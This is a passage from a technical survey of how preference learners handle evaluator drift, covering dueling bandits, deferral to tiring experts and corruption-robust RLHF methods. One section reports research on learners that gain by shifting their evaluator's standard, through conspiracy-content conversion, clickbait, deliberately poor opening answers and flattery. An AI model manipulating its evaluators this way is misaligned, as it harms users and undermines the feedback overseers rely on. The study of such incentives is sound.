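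They repaired this by having all 50 reward models vote on each pair of behaviours and averaging the votes into a new label between 0 and 1. A reward model trained on these labels did best with both groups of evaluators, and it beat rewards hand-designed by experts in Find Treasure and Hide and Seek. Pooling all the evaluators' data worked better than voting in Bowling but worse in the other two games. Because voting averages judgments, it would keep a shift that the evaluators share, such as expecting more as the agent improves.

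### Does Pref-GUIDE's data show drift?

Ji and Chen argue that evaluators change their criteria as the agent learns. To support this, they used an image model to convert short clips of the agent's behaviour into numbers, then plotted the clips so that similar ones were close together. Neighbouring clips often had very different scores. They also compared near-identical clips at least 100 time steps apart, and those scores differed widely too.

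Plain noise would produce the same pattern. If an evaluator's standard never moves but each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3, two scores for identical behaviour will typically differ by about 0.42, whether they are five seconds or five minutes apart. With drift, the expected squared difference is

2 × noise variance + (shift between the two times)²

Only the second term tends to grow with the gap, so Ji and Chen needed to compare similar clips close together in time with similar clips far apart, but they left out the close pairs. They could also have checked the direction of the differences, since under their explanation, exploring should score lower later in training.

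Each clip also contains only three images. Moving through an empty corridor may be sensible exploration in the first minute but pointless after the agent has searched there twice. The evaluator remembers the earlier visits, so a lower score the third time could reflect worse behaviour rather than a changed standard.

Better evidence is that the agents did worse when Ji and Chen removed the five-second windows. If all the errors were independent noise, comparing scores given far apart should be as reliable as comparing scores given close together. The result suggests that something about the scoring changed slowly, though it could have been the strictness, the criteria or the situations the agent had reached.

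### When to stop following the evaluator

Tracking drift can also tell a system when to rely on someone else. In learning to defer, a classifier labels some cases itself and passes the rest to a human expert. Mou and colleagues let this decision depend on time:

pass case x to the expert at time t if the expert's chance of being right at time t ≥ the classifier's confidence in its best label

If the classifier is 90% confident about an image, the system should pass the image to an expert who is currently right 97% of the time, but classify it itself once the expert's accuracy has fallen to 70%. Mou and colleagues estimated the expert's current accuracy with a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one case to the next. Its inputs include whether the expert was right the last time the system consulted them.

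They tested this on simulated experts whose accuracy followed the records of three real CIFAR-10H workers. One worker's accuracy fell more sharply than the others', after about 120 images. For the expert based on that worker, replacing the fixed rule with the time-dependent one raised the combined accuracy of the classifier and expert from 90.38% to 93.70%. For the other two, combined accuracy rose from 91.51% to 93.66% and from 93.93% to 94.84%.

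Most of the gain came from knowing the pattern in advance. When the researchers withheld all feedback about whether the expert had been right, accuracy for the first worker's pattern fell only to 93.34%. Feedback therefore added 0.36 points, and the time pattern learned in training added 2.96. A simpler version, which learned a separate deferral rule for each of 50 positions in the session, reached 93.83%. These fixed rules would help with a new expert only if that person tired on the same schedule.

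Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the timetable. When the researchers lowered the first expert's accuracy by 15 points for five steps, feedback contributed 0.58 points, but the system's total advantage over the fixed rule shrank from 3.3 points to 2.4.

When the researchers also replayed the first worker's 200 real answers, the advantage was 3.8 points (95% interval: 1.7 to 6.0). But they had calculated the accuracy pattern used in training from those same answers, so this isn't an independent test of whether the system can predict when a worker will tire.

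Tracking drift helps only when the drift changes the best decision. In a second experiment, Mou and colleagues simulated a radiologist whose performance varied over a working week. The drift they first derived from published studies was too small to change which cases the system should pass on, so they amplified it. The gains in that experiment therefore come from a stress test. A small drift in a chatbot evaluator's criteria may also be safe to ignore if it never changes which answer wins.

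### Fatigue or a change of mind

Mou and colleagues can treat a fall in agreement as a fall in accuracy, because their images have correct labels. Without such labels, a tracker that uses only recent choices will adjust to an evaluator who has started skimming as readily as to one who has changed their mind after careful thought.

A learner should follow some changes in an evaluator's judgements. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that people usually judge a chatbot's answer before acting on it, and that this first judgement can be incomplete or misleading. For example, someone might praise an exercise plan on first reading, then rate it lower after trying to follow it for a month. The learner should give the later judgement more weight because it is based on better information.

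Choosing the memory that best predicts the next session would not settle the question, because a tired evaluator's recent labels also predict their next ones well. A memory longer than one session does help with ordinary tiredness. If the evaluator tires every afternoon and recovers overnight, an estimate based on the last hour will swing each day, while one based on several whole sessions will average over the swings. But the longer-memory estimate would still follow an evaluator who has skimmed in every session since session 7.

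Response times could provide another clue. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses them to help a reward model adapt to new preferences, since choices alone can leave those preferences ambiguous. A developer could also use them to look for skimming. An evaluator who has stopped reading carefully should speed up most on long answers, while one who still reads everything but now prefers brevity need not. Practice also makes people faster, so this pattern would be only a hint of skimming.

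The two possible mistakes in the running example do not cost the same. If the change was fatigue and the evaluator would still choose A 70% of the time with full attention, a learner that switches to B gives them the answer they like less in 70% of cases instead of 30%. If the change was genuine and the learner stays with A, it does so in 60% of cases instead of 40%. Let q be the probability that the change was genuine. The evaluator's expected preference for A is then

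q × 40% + (1 − q) × 70%

This falls below 50% only when q is above two-thirds, so a developer should let the learner switch to B only if a considered change of mind is at least twice as likely as fatigue.

If fatigue looks more likely, the developer can target an earlier date instead. Son and colleagues note that their method could discount labels on both sides of any chosen time. When the discount stays at 0.7 but is centred on session 3, the same 1,000 labels give A 66% instead of 46.5%.

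## Tracking drift while choosing the next question

The learners in the previous section used labels that a developer had already collected. A learner that is still collecting labels can also choose its next question, but it can detect a change only in the pairs it keeps asking about.

The standard model of this problem is the dueling bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine, because a gambler must try several machines to find the one that pays best. The learner has K options, such as versions of a chatbot. In each round it shows the evaluator two of them and sees only which one the evaluator prefers. The goal is to find the best option while showing poor ones as rarely as possible. The learner may also pair an option with itself. It learns nothing from that round, but it avoids showing a worse option if the one it chose is the best.

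Regret measures what the learner loses in each round:

regret = average, over the two options shown, of (chance that the best option would beat it − 0.5)

If the best option beats the first option 70% of the time, and the second option is the best one, the regret is (0.2 + 0) / 2 = 0.1.

### A fixed or a moving benchmark

The learner's total loss depends on what "best" means when preferences change. Kleine Buening and Saha (2022) give an example with two options in *ANACONDA*. Option 1 always wins in the first half of a 10,000-round project, and option 2 always wins in the second half. A learner that shows only option 1 loses nothing compared with using any single option throughout, because each option is best for 5,000 rounds. But it shows the evaluator the wrong option in every round of the second half.

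Dynamic regret corrects this by comparing the learner with each round's best option. In the example, the learner loses 0.5 in each of the last 5,000 rounds, so its dynamic regret is 2,500.

In the running example, type A is the better fixed choice over all ten sessions. A learner that showed only A would have no regret against that benchmark, but its dynamic regret would be 400 × 0.1 = 40, because B wins 60% of comparisons in the last four sessions. The actual project compared A with B every time, so it always showed one worse answer, and its dynamic regret was 600 × 0.1 + 400 × 0.05 = 80. The extra 40 came from collecting the labels that revealed the change.

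No learner can keep dynamic regret low if preferences may reverse unpredictably in every round, so any useful guarantee depends on how much preferences change.

### An algorithm for changing preferences

Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, run two copies of EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm, against each other. Each copy keeps a weight for every option, and all weights start equal. A round then goes as follows:

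1. Each copy picks an option at random, mostly in proportion to its weights. It reserves a small share of its picks for choosing among all K options equally.
2. The evaluator compares the two picks. The copy whose option wins gets a reward of 1, and the other gets 0.
3. Each copy divides its reward by the probability with which it made that pick. Without this step, options that it picks often would gain weight just because it picks them often. A small bonus for every option keeps the estimates stable.
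4. Each copy raises the weights of options with high estimated rewards.
5. Each copy adds a small fraction of its total weight to every option.

Each copy does best by choosing options that beat the other copy's picks, so both tend towards the best option. The last step lets the algorithm follow a change. Without it, an option that had lost for thousands of rounds would have almost no weight and might need to win for about as many rounds to recover.

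Saha and Gupta proved two limits on dynamic regret over T rounds. If preferences switch S times and stay fixed in between, regret is of order

√(S × K × T)

If preferences change gradually, the limit depends on the total variation V. To calculate V, take the largest change in any pair's win probability from each round to the next, and add these changes up. Regret is then of order

V^(1/3) × K^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

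With 10 options, 10,000 rounds and 4 switches, the first formula gives a regret of about 630. With a total variation of 2 (for example, ten shifts of 20 percentage points each), the second gives about 1,260. Both figures leave out constants and logarithms. A regret of 630 is 0.063 per round, so on average the best option would beat the options shown about 56% of the time.

Saha and Gupta also proved that no algorithm can improve on either formula by more than constant and logarithmic factors. In their proof, one option has a slight advantage, and each switch reassigns that advantage at random, so the learner has to search again.

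More labels reduce regret per round only if the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of labels. Over a million rounds, it would fall to about 0.006 with 4 switches but stay at 0.063 with 400.

The omitted factors matter for a project of ordinary size. For a guarantee that holds 90% of the time, the logarithm in the first bound is about 14.5, which raises the figure from 630 to roughly 9,200. That is more than any learner can lose, since the maximum is 0.5 per round, or 5,000 in all. The formula is therefore better evidence of how regret grows than of how much a developer should expect to lose.

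It isn't much help in the running example either. With one switch, two options and 1,000 comparisons, it comes to about 45 even without the omitted factors, which is more than the 40 lost by a learner that showed A from the start and ignored the change.

In simulations with randomly drifting preferences and up to a million rounds, the algorithm did slightly better in long runs than REX3, an older algorithm with no guarantee on dynamic regret. Because the difference was small, the newer algorithm's proven guarantee is a stronger reason to use it than its measured performance.

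### When the number of changes is unknown

The algorithm needs S in advance to set how fast the weights move. If the developer doesn't know S, the bound becomes S√(KT), or about 1,260 in the example with four switches. S also counts every change in preferences, including those that don't affect which option is best. Suppose option 1 always beats options 2 and 3 by 55% to 45%, while 2 and 3 swap places in every round. Preferences then change in each of the 10,000 rounds, even though option 1 is always the best.

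Kleine Buening and Saha's algorithm, ANACONDA, deals with both problems. It doesn't need to know the number of changes, and its bound counts only changes in which option is best. It keeps a set of good options, compares random pairs from that set, and drops an option when another has beaten it by more than chance would explain.

Dropping options creates a blind spot. A learner that dropped B after the third session of the running example would no longer be comparing it with A in session 7, when B began to win. ANACONDA therefore schedules "replays" at random times, during which every option returns for a while. The chance that a replay of length m starts in a given round is

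1 / √(m × rounds since the last restart)

After 100 rounds, a 16-round replay has a 2.5% chance of starting, and a 64-round replay has half that chance. Short replays detect large changes quickly, and the rarer long ones detect small changes. Once every option has been bad at some point since the last restart, the algorithm starts again with all of them.

The bound is of order K√(ST), where S now counts only changes of the best option. In the example, that is 2,000, worse than the 1,260 for Saha and Gupta's algorithm without knowledge of S. If every switch changes the best option, ANACONDA has the better bound only when there are more switches than options. Its advantage is larger when most changes affect only inferior options. The proven bound also includes the cube of a logarithm as a factor, about 780 at 10,000 rounds, which makes it too large to guarantee anything for a project of this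 size.

### Which shifts a learner can track

A change in the best option may be harmless. If B overtakes A by one percentage point, a learner that stays with A loses very little. A shift is significant only when every option has, over some stretch since the last significant shift, lost too much to count as safe. In *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, Suk and Agarwal (2023) found that, without further conditions, regret cannot depend on the number of significant shifts alone.

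Their counterexample has three options and two possible sets of preferences, one of which applies at random in each round. Option 1 always beats option 3 under the first set and always loses to it under the second. Option 2 is almost level with both under either set, so it is always safe, and no significant shift ever occurs. But whichever pair the learner compares, each option wins half the time over many rounds.

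The learner therefore can't tell which option is safe. Always choosing option 2 doesn't solve this, because option 1 might be the safe one in another project that produced exactly the same labels. For any learner, some such case leads to a regret of at least T/8, or 1,250 in 10,000 rounds.

Two conditions together rule this out. Suppose X usually beats Y and Y usually beats Z, and call the amount by which a win rate exceeds 50% a lead:

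- Under strong stochastic transitivity, X's lead over Z is at least as large as each of the other two leads.
- Under the stochastic triangle inequality, X's lead over Z is no larger than the other two leads added together.

The counterexample breaks the second condition because two tiny leads add up to a certain win. Suk and Agarwal built another that breaks only the first. When both conditions hold in every round, their algorithm METASWIFT achieves regret of order √(KLT), up to logarithmic factors, without needing to know L, the number of significant shifts.

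The Bradley-Terry model satisfies both conditions. If X beats Y 70% of the time and Y beats Z 70% of the time, the model predicts that X beats Z about 84% of the time. That is 34 points above 50%, which is between 20 and 40. The conditions apply only to preferences at any one moment, so the evaluator's criteria may still change over time.

Real choices may break the second condition. An evaluator might barely notice the difference in length between X and Y, or between Y and Z, but clearly notice the difference between X and Z. A pool of evaluators can also reproduce the counterexample without anyone drifting, if two people with opposite tastes answer in random order. The developer can then record who answered and track each person separately, a remedy the theorem doesn't consider.

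### Contextual and language-model settings

The algorithms described so far choose from a short list, but a developer may want to tune a continuous setting, such as how much weight a reward gives to brevity. Lu, Jadav and colleagues (2026), motivated partly by language-model training, prove guarantees for this case in *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback*. Their algorithm picks a random direction, compares two settings slightly to either side of the current one along that direction, and moves towards the winner.

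Dynamic regret is of order T^(3/4) × √(1 + P/D), where P is the total distance the best setting moves and D is the width of the allowed range. The learner doesn't need P as an input. If the best setting moves three times the width of the range, regret doubles compared with a best setting that never moves.

The learner needs to know how strongly a small difference in quality affects the evaluator's choice. When the evaluator loses attention, that effect weakens, so the learner will underestimate how far it should move.

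Another approach describes options by their features, so a label on one answer also improves estimates for similar answers. *Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent* (2026) gives bounds for such models under gradual drift and abrupt changes. Its algorithm uses memory and computation per round that do not grow over time. The algorithm receives a reward for one option rather than a comparison between two, so the result does not directly cover pairwise labels.

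*PREFER* (2026) tested tracking in a system that summarises product reviews for a particular user. The test simulated a user whose interest moved gradually from one aspect of a product to another. Two versions of the system adapted to this shift after a lag. The version that chose reviews partly at random recovered better, probably because it kept gathering feedback on aspects that had seemed unimportant. Because the user was simulated, the test shows that such exploration can help, but not how real readers change.

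In a conversation, the answers shown may also affect what the user asks next. In *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2025) showed that this multiplies the main term of the best achievable regret by H^(1/3), where H is the number of steps in an episode. With eight steps, that term doubles. But they measure regret against one fixed strategy, so low regret would not show that the learner had kept up with drift.

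### Counting a tired preference as the truth

Dynamic regret takes the evaluator's preference in each round as correct, so, like the tracking methods in the previous section, it does not distinguish fatigue from a change of mind. Suppose a learner in the running example shows only A for six sessions, and then either keeps showing A or switches at once to B. Its regret over the last 400 rounds depends on what the evaluator would prefer with full attention:

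| Learner after session 6 | If the evaluator changed their mind | If the evaluator is skimming and would still prefer A 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps showing A | 40 | 0 |
| Switches to B | 0 | 80 |

Ordinary dynamic regret uses the middle column in both cases, because it is calculated from the preferences the evaluator actually shows.

If an evaluator becomes so tired that every choice is random, every option wins half the time. The best option then has no lead over any other, so dynamic regret stops growing. The learner's performance is perfect by this measure, even though the labels it collects are worthless.

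### When the questions cause the drift

Much of this theory also assumes that the learner's questions don't affect the evaluator's preferences. Lu et al. and Tsuchiya et al. both assume that the sequence of preferences is fixed before the learner begins. *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (2023) notes that in earlier work on dueling bandits, too, preferences don't depend on what people have already seen.

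Fatigue breaks this assumption because it depends on how many questions the learner asks. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) simulates annotators whose fatigue rises by one unit for every 20 additional labels, a rate that is assumed rather than measured. The system considers fatigue when choosing who should label the next item.

A learner can also change the mix of answers the evaluator sees. As it improves, it shows fewer poor answers, and their rarity may shift the evaluator's standard, as in the dot experiments.

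Khosravi, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *Preferences Evolve And So Should Your Bandits*, model effects of this kind for advertisements and recommendations. A hidden state q, between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward from every option, and each choice moves it:

new q = (1 − λ) × old q + λ × b

Here b is the level towards which the chosen option pulls the state, and λ is how fast it does so. We can apply the model to an evaluator by treating q as attention and a useful label as the reward. Suppose λ is 0.1, and a hard question gets a useful label from a fresh evaluator 90% of the time but pulls attention towards 0.4. An easy question gets a useful label from a fresh evaluator 60% of the time and pulls attention towards 1.

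Ordinary dynamic regret doesn't account for how a learner's questions tire the evaluator. The hard question is the better choice at any given level of attention, so a learner that always asks it has no ordinary dynamic regret. But after eight hard questions, attention has fallen to 0.66, and the chance of a useful label is 59%. That chance eventually falls to 36%, while a learner that asked only easy questions would still have a 60% chance.

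Khosravi and colleagues instead compare the learner with the best whole sequence of choices, counting each choice's later effects. They show that standard bandit algorithms can fall behind this benchmark by a constant amount per round, however long they run. For moderate values of λ, their algorithm repeatedly chooses the most restorative option until the state has recovered, then tests another. In labelling, this would mean giving the evaluator easy questions before trying a new kind of hard question.

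In other models, a person tires of each option separately. In *Non-Stationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2017), a person responds less to an action each time they receive it, and recovers when it stops. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2020) shows why a learner then has to plan ahead. For example, two options might have base rewards of 1 and 1.75. An option's reward is its base reward minus its current satiation. Using an option adds 1 to its satiation, and all satiation halves after each round.

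Over three rounds, a learner that always takes the highest immediate reward can use the second option every time and earn 1.75 + 1.25 + 1 = 4. If it uses the first option in the middle round, the second option's reward has time to recover, and the total is 1.75 + 1 + 1.5 = 4.25. This model suits an evaluator who is bored with one topic. Khosravi and colleagues' shared state fits general fatigue better, because switching topics may not restore attention.

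### When a learner gains by shifting the standard

If a learner can affect the evaluator's standard and plans ahead, changing the standard may be the easiest way to get good scores. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate this with Bob, who uses a recommendation system and does not want to see conspiracy theories. By his current standard, he scores the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer who scores each later one at +100. Over three or more steps, the total is positive, so a system that maximises Bob's scores as he gives them will convert him, even though he objected at the start.

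They also proved a more general result for cases with two possible standards and no way back to the first. If the learner can earn a clearly higher average score after the shift than it could without it, then over a long enough period, every optimal strategy causes the shift. Planning less far ahead removes some of these incentives but not all. For example, clickbait raises the score immediately, and only a learner that plans further ahead would account for the trust it destroys.

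Chatbot evaluators could be open to similar influence, for example through the contrast effect that Toker and colleagues found. Suppose a learner opens a session with two terrible answers and loses 4 points on each, but every later score rises by 0.2 as a result. The learner makes up the loss after 40 more answers, and over a session of 100 it gains a net 11.6 points without improving anything. Having the evaluator choose between the learner's own answers would remove this incentive, but the learner could still change the evaluator's criteria.

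Scoring everything by the evaluator's original standard would prevent the learner from following a genuine change of mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either can encourage unwanted influence or is too cautious. The most cautious one allows a strategy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every standard the person could come to hold. In Bob's case, the only option that meets this test is doing nothing.

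They also suggest that ordinary RLHF resembles scoring by the final standard, because people judge an answer after it may have persuaded them. On this reading, flattery and hiding information are ways of influencing the evaluator. The argument rests on mathematics and small invented examples, so it shows that the incentive can exist but doesn't establish how often trained systems act on it. *Influencing Bandits* (2024) makes such influence the explicit goal, and its learner chooses what to show in order to shape a population's preferences.

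A developer can limit the problem by keeping some comparisons, such as anchor pairs, out of the learner's control. If the standard moves, evaluators who have never seen the learner's answers can show whether exposure to those answers caused the change. In the running example, a week's break would also help identify the cause. If A's win rate returned to about 70% and then fell again as the sessions resumed, fatigue would be the likelier explanation. A standard dueling bandit can't include such a break because it selects a comparison in every round.

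## Third treatment: guard against drifted labels as outliers

A learner that tracks drift adapts to two weeks of careless labelling as readily as to a change of mind. The third treatment instead assumes that most labels follow the standard the developer wants, and that a limited share may be wrong in any way. Unlike flips at a fixed rate, the wrong labels can all favour B or all come from the same four sessions.

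Statisticians call this the contamination model:

distribution of labels = (1 − ε) × intended distribution + ε × any other distribution

Here ε is the contaminated share of the data. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) assumes that each observation is corrupted independently at random, so the number of corrupted observations varies. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, allow a worse kind of corruption, in which an attacker inspects the whole data set and then changes up to a share ε of it. Drift is closer to this attack than to random corruption, because drifted labels arrive together and lean the same way.

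### Mean, trimmed mean and median

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of bad values that can move the estimate arbitrarily far. Suppose five evaluators score an answer 6, 6, 7, 8 and 8, but some of them type 80 by mistake. In this example, the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest.

| Scores | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 7, 8, 8 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7 |
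| 6, 6, 7, 8, 80 | 21.4 | 7.0 | 7 |
| 6, 6, 7, 80, 80 | 35.8 | 31.0 | 7 |
| 6, 6, 80, 80, 80 | 50.4 | 55.3 | 80 |

With five scores, one bad score can ruin the mean, two can ruin a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest scores, and three can ruin the median. The breakdown point is the share of bad values needed to ruin an estimate. In a large sample, it is practically zero for the mean, 20% for a trimmed mean that drops a fifth of the values at each end, and 50% for the median. Past 50%, most of the values are bad, and you can't identify them from the scores alone.

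When no labels have drifted and the errors follow a bell curve, the median needs about 57% more observations than the mean to be equally precise.

### The median session in the running example

A single comparison records only A or B, so the median of 1,000 labels would show which type won more often but not by how much. A developer can instead treat each session's win rate as one observation. In order of size, the ten sessions are

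40, 40, 40, 40, 70, 70, 70, 70, 70, 70

The fifth and sixth values are both 70, so the median is 70. The learner therefore prefers A, at 70%. With a window of the last three sessions, it gave A 40% and preferred B.

If the evaluator had changed earlier, from session 5 onwards, four sessions would give 70% and six would give 40%, so the median would be 40%. The learner would then prefer B and treat the first four sessions as the outliers, even though the labels from any one session are no better or worse than before and the evaluator changed for the same reason.

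| First session at 40% | Pooled rate | Median session | Last three sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session 7 | 58% | 70% | 40% |
| Session 6 | 55% | 55% | 40% |
| Session 5 | 52% | 40% | 40% |

The median reflects whichever standard was in force for most of the sessions, which depends partly on how the sessions were scheduled. In the original example, the median would fall to 40% once the evaluator had completed 13 sessions. If the evaluator had learned something in the first six, the median would reflect the mistaken standard for six sessions and then shift to the newer one, without any new evidence about which standard was right.

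The same resistance to change is useful when a lapse is temporary. If the evaluator was exhausted in sessions 7 to 10 and returned to 70% in session 11, the median would have been right throughout.

Real sessions also vary, so drift in one direction still pulls the median. If the first six sessions had given 64, 67, 69, 71, 73 and 76%, their average would be 70%, but with four more sessions at 40%, the median of all ten would be 65.5%, midway between the two lowest of the first six.

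### A budget for corrupted comparisons

A learner that chooses its own questions can make a similar assumption, that most feedback is genuine but an adversary may alter some of it, up to a total of C. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) introduced this assumption for bandits, motivated by click fraud, fake reviews and spam.

Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil (2021), in *Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption*, extended the idea to comparisons, where C counts the results that the adversary reverses. They showed that a small number of reversals, growing only with the logarithm of the project's length, can make earlier algorithms fail, because they may drop the best option early after a few false defeats and never try it again.

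Their own algorithm never drops an option. It keeps a current champion and compares it with a randomly chosen challenger, favoring challengers that seem nearly as good. A challenger replaces the champion once it has won most of their comparisons, so the algorithm is slow to follow a real change. After six sessions of the running example, A leads B by 240 wins. If B then won 60 of every 100 comparisons, it would need another 1,200 to catch up.

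Agarwal and colleagues proved that regret grows in proportion to C, and that no algorithm can avoid this. Their argument for the second point also shows the limits of treating drifted labels as outliers. Suppose the evaluator truly prefers A 70% of the time, but an adversary reverses 57% of A's wins. A's recorded rate falls to 0.7 × 0.43 ≈ 30%, so the labels look like those of an honest evaluator who prefers B 70% of the time. A learner that does well in one case will do badly in the other. Suk and Agarwal, who measure dynamic regret, would count the same labels as a real change in preference that the learner should follow.

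To see what C is in the running example, assume that A's 70% is the standard to protect. Turning 70 wins into 40 takes at least 30 reversals, so each session after the sixth adds 30 to C. By the tenth session C is 120, or 12% of the labels, even though 40% of the sessions have drifted. If the drift lasts, the total keeps growing:

| Sessions | Comparisons (T) | Reversals (C) | √T |
|---|---|---|---|
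| 10 | 1,000 | 120 | 32 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 420 | 45 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 2,820 | 100 |

The last column is there because Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, proved a limit on regret of order

d√T + dC

where d is the number of features that describe the options. The first term is the ordinary cost of learning from honest labels, and the second is the cost of the reversals. One bad afternoon adds 30 to C and then stops mattering, since its cost per comparison shrinks as the project goes on. With lasting drift, C approaches 30% of T, so the limit on regret per comparison never falls towards zero. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) improves on the bound that Agarwal and colleagues proved, but it too promises shrinking regret per comparison only if C becomes a vanishing share of T.

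A developer also has to guess C in advance to use the algorithm by Di and colleagues. The bound rises with the guess, but guarantees nothing if the guess is too low. A guess of √T keeps regret at the same order as with clean labels. For the 1,000 comparisons in the running example, that allows 32 reversals. The first drifted session uses 30, and the second exceeds the allowance.

The algorithm limits the effect of corrupted labels by giving less weight to labels on unfamiliar kinds of pairs, where one false label can do the most damage. This does little to help when an evaluator's standards drift while judging the same kind of pair repeatedly. A versus B becomes more familiar with every session, so the late labels would count at least as much as the early ones.

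Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, tried a more hopeful assumption, that people's errors shrink as they gain experience. In their model, an error shifts the difference in quality that the evaluator perceives, and the shift in round t is at most proportional to t^(ρ − 1). They proved that regret must be at least of order

max(√T, T^ρ)

When ρ is 0.5, errors fade fast enough to leave the order of regret unchanged. When ρ is 0.75, the second term is 1,000 after 10,000 comparisons, and the first is 100. When ρ is 1, errors never fade and regret grows linearly with T. Shrinking errors describe the practice effect that Toker and colleagues measured fairly well, but not fatigue or new criteria. In the running example, the log-odds for A drop by 1.25 after session 6 and stay at the lower level, so ρ is 1.

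### Trimming stored comparisons

When the labels are already in storage, a learner can look for those that don't fit. Mandal and colleagues do this with trimmed maximum likelihood, which repeats two steps:

1. Fit a reward model to the labels currently kept.
2. Keep the share 1 − ε of all the labels that this model finds most likely, and drop the rest.

The first stage stops when the fit hardly improves. A second stage then trains the learner cautiously, allowing for possible errors in the reward model. The guaranteed limit on the final loss depends on how well the stored examples cover the situations that matter. With the best coverage, the limit is almost proportional to the contamination ε. Under two weaker conditions, it grows with √ε or, for small ε, with the fourth root of ε, so halving ε lowers the limit by only 29% or 16%, respectively.

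In the running example, suppose the developer knows that 12% of the labels are wrong, so the learner drops 120. Because A leads overall, every vote for B is less likely than every vote for A, and all 120 come from B's 420 votes. That leaves 580 wins for A and 300 for B, or 66% for A. This is closer to 70% than the pooled 58%, but only because the learner deleted votes for B, regardless of session. If it picked among B's votes at random, about 51 of those deleted would come from the first six sessions, when nothing was wrong. For a steady evaluator with a true rate of 70%, the same trimming would give 80%.

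A vote for B is not an outlier when B truly wins 30% of the time. Trimming works better when most pairs have an obvious winner, because a wrong label then stands out.

Later methods replace the all-or-nothing cut with a gradual one. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, changed the loss in DPO so that a label loses influence as it becomes less believable. If the model gives the recorded choice a chance p, the label's pull on the model is proportional to 1 − p in ordinary DPO, and to p²(1 − p) in their version, Hölder-DPO, at its default setting:

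| Chance of the recorded choice | Pull in DPO | Pull in Hölder-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.147 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.063 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.009 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.0001 |

In ordinary DPO, the labels that the model considers least likely therefore have the most influence on training, while in Hölder-DPO they have almost none. The theory requires that fewer than half of the labels are wrong and that a correct model gives wrong labels a probability near zero. The running example fails the second condition because votes for B have a 30% probability under the old standard, so each still has nearly half the influence of a vote for A.

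Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, combine the model's prediction with a reliability score for each evaluator. If p is the model's chance for the recorded choice and r is the evaluator's reliability, then

confidence in the label = p × r / [p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r)]

Suppose an evaluator with a reliability of 0.8 picks an answer that the model gives a 30% chance. The confidence in that label is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) = 63%, so training gives 63% of the weight to the recorded label and 37% to its opposite. The evaluator's reliability then becomes the average confidence in all their labels. On AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of chatbot answers, the method raised win rates by up to 7.0 percentage points.

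Mandal and colleagues' problem has a successor with several learners, in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026).

### Which errors the tests contained

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tests the most varied set of simulated mistakes. It trains simulated robots from comparisons between short clips of their behaviour. It drops labels that are too unlikely under the reward model, and reverses a label if the model gave it less than one chance in 1,000. The main tests flipped up to 30% of labels at random. With 30% flipped, a robot arm trained with RIME succeeded in pressing a button in 80% of attempts, against 22% for the method that RIME builds on. Further tests simulated evaluators who call close pairs equal, skip pairs in which both clips are poor, or judge mainly by the end of a clip.

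All of these simulated evaluators behave the same way from start to finish. RIME also filters surprising labels less strictly early in training than later, when the reward model should be more accurate. It would therefore tend to be stricter with an evaluator whose criteria changed late in the project than with one who made mistakes at the start.

In one RIME test, five students with no background in robotics made 100 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Their choices disagreed with an expert-designed reward almost 40% of the time, yet the robot learned to do several backflips in a row. This is encouraging for the use of real human labels, but the disagreements could be slips or a different idea of a good backflip, and 100 comparisons leave little time for drift.

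Fujisawa and colleagues also flipped 10% to 40% of labels at random, and Di and colleagues used synthetic data. Random flips are a poor substitute for drift because they are spread evenly over the project and every kind of answer, so they stand out from the clean labels around them, whereas drifted labels agree with one another.

Hölder-DPO and RE-PO don't use the dates of labels, so they couldn't separate any drift in real preference data from other disagreement. Fujisawa and colleagues estimate that about 25% of the labels in Anthropic's preference data are wrong, but the true share is unknown. In their film-review test, where the true share was 40%, the estimate ranged from 24% to 44% depending on a setting the developer chooses. Among the labels their method removed, they often found requests a model should refuse where both answers gave the information. An evaluator has no good choice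 there, so an unclear guideline may have caused these labels, rather than carelessness or drift.

### Screening evaluators

Developers can also use attention checks to remove evaluators instead of individual labels. These checks are good at catching people who click at random. With ten checks and a pass mark of eight, a random clicker passes only about 5% of the time. The checks are much worse at catching brief lapses. The CIFAR-10H worker, for example, passed nine of ten. An evaluator who skims or has adopted new criteria may still pass every check.

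A rule that compares each week with the last can miss gradual drift. Suppose the developer flags anyone whose average score on anchor items moves by more than 0.3 points in a week. An evaluator who becomes 0.1 points stricter every week never triggers the rule, but is 2 points stricter after 20 weeks. Comparing each week with the evaluator's first weeks would catch this, provided the averages are precise enough.

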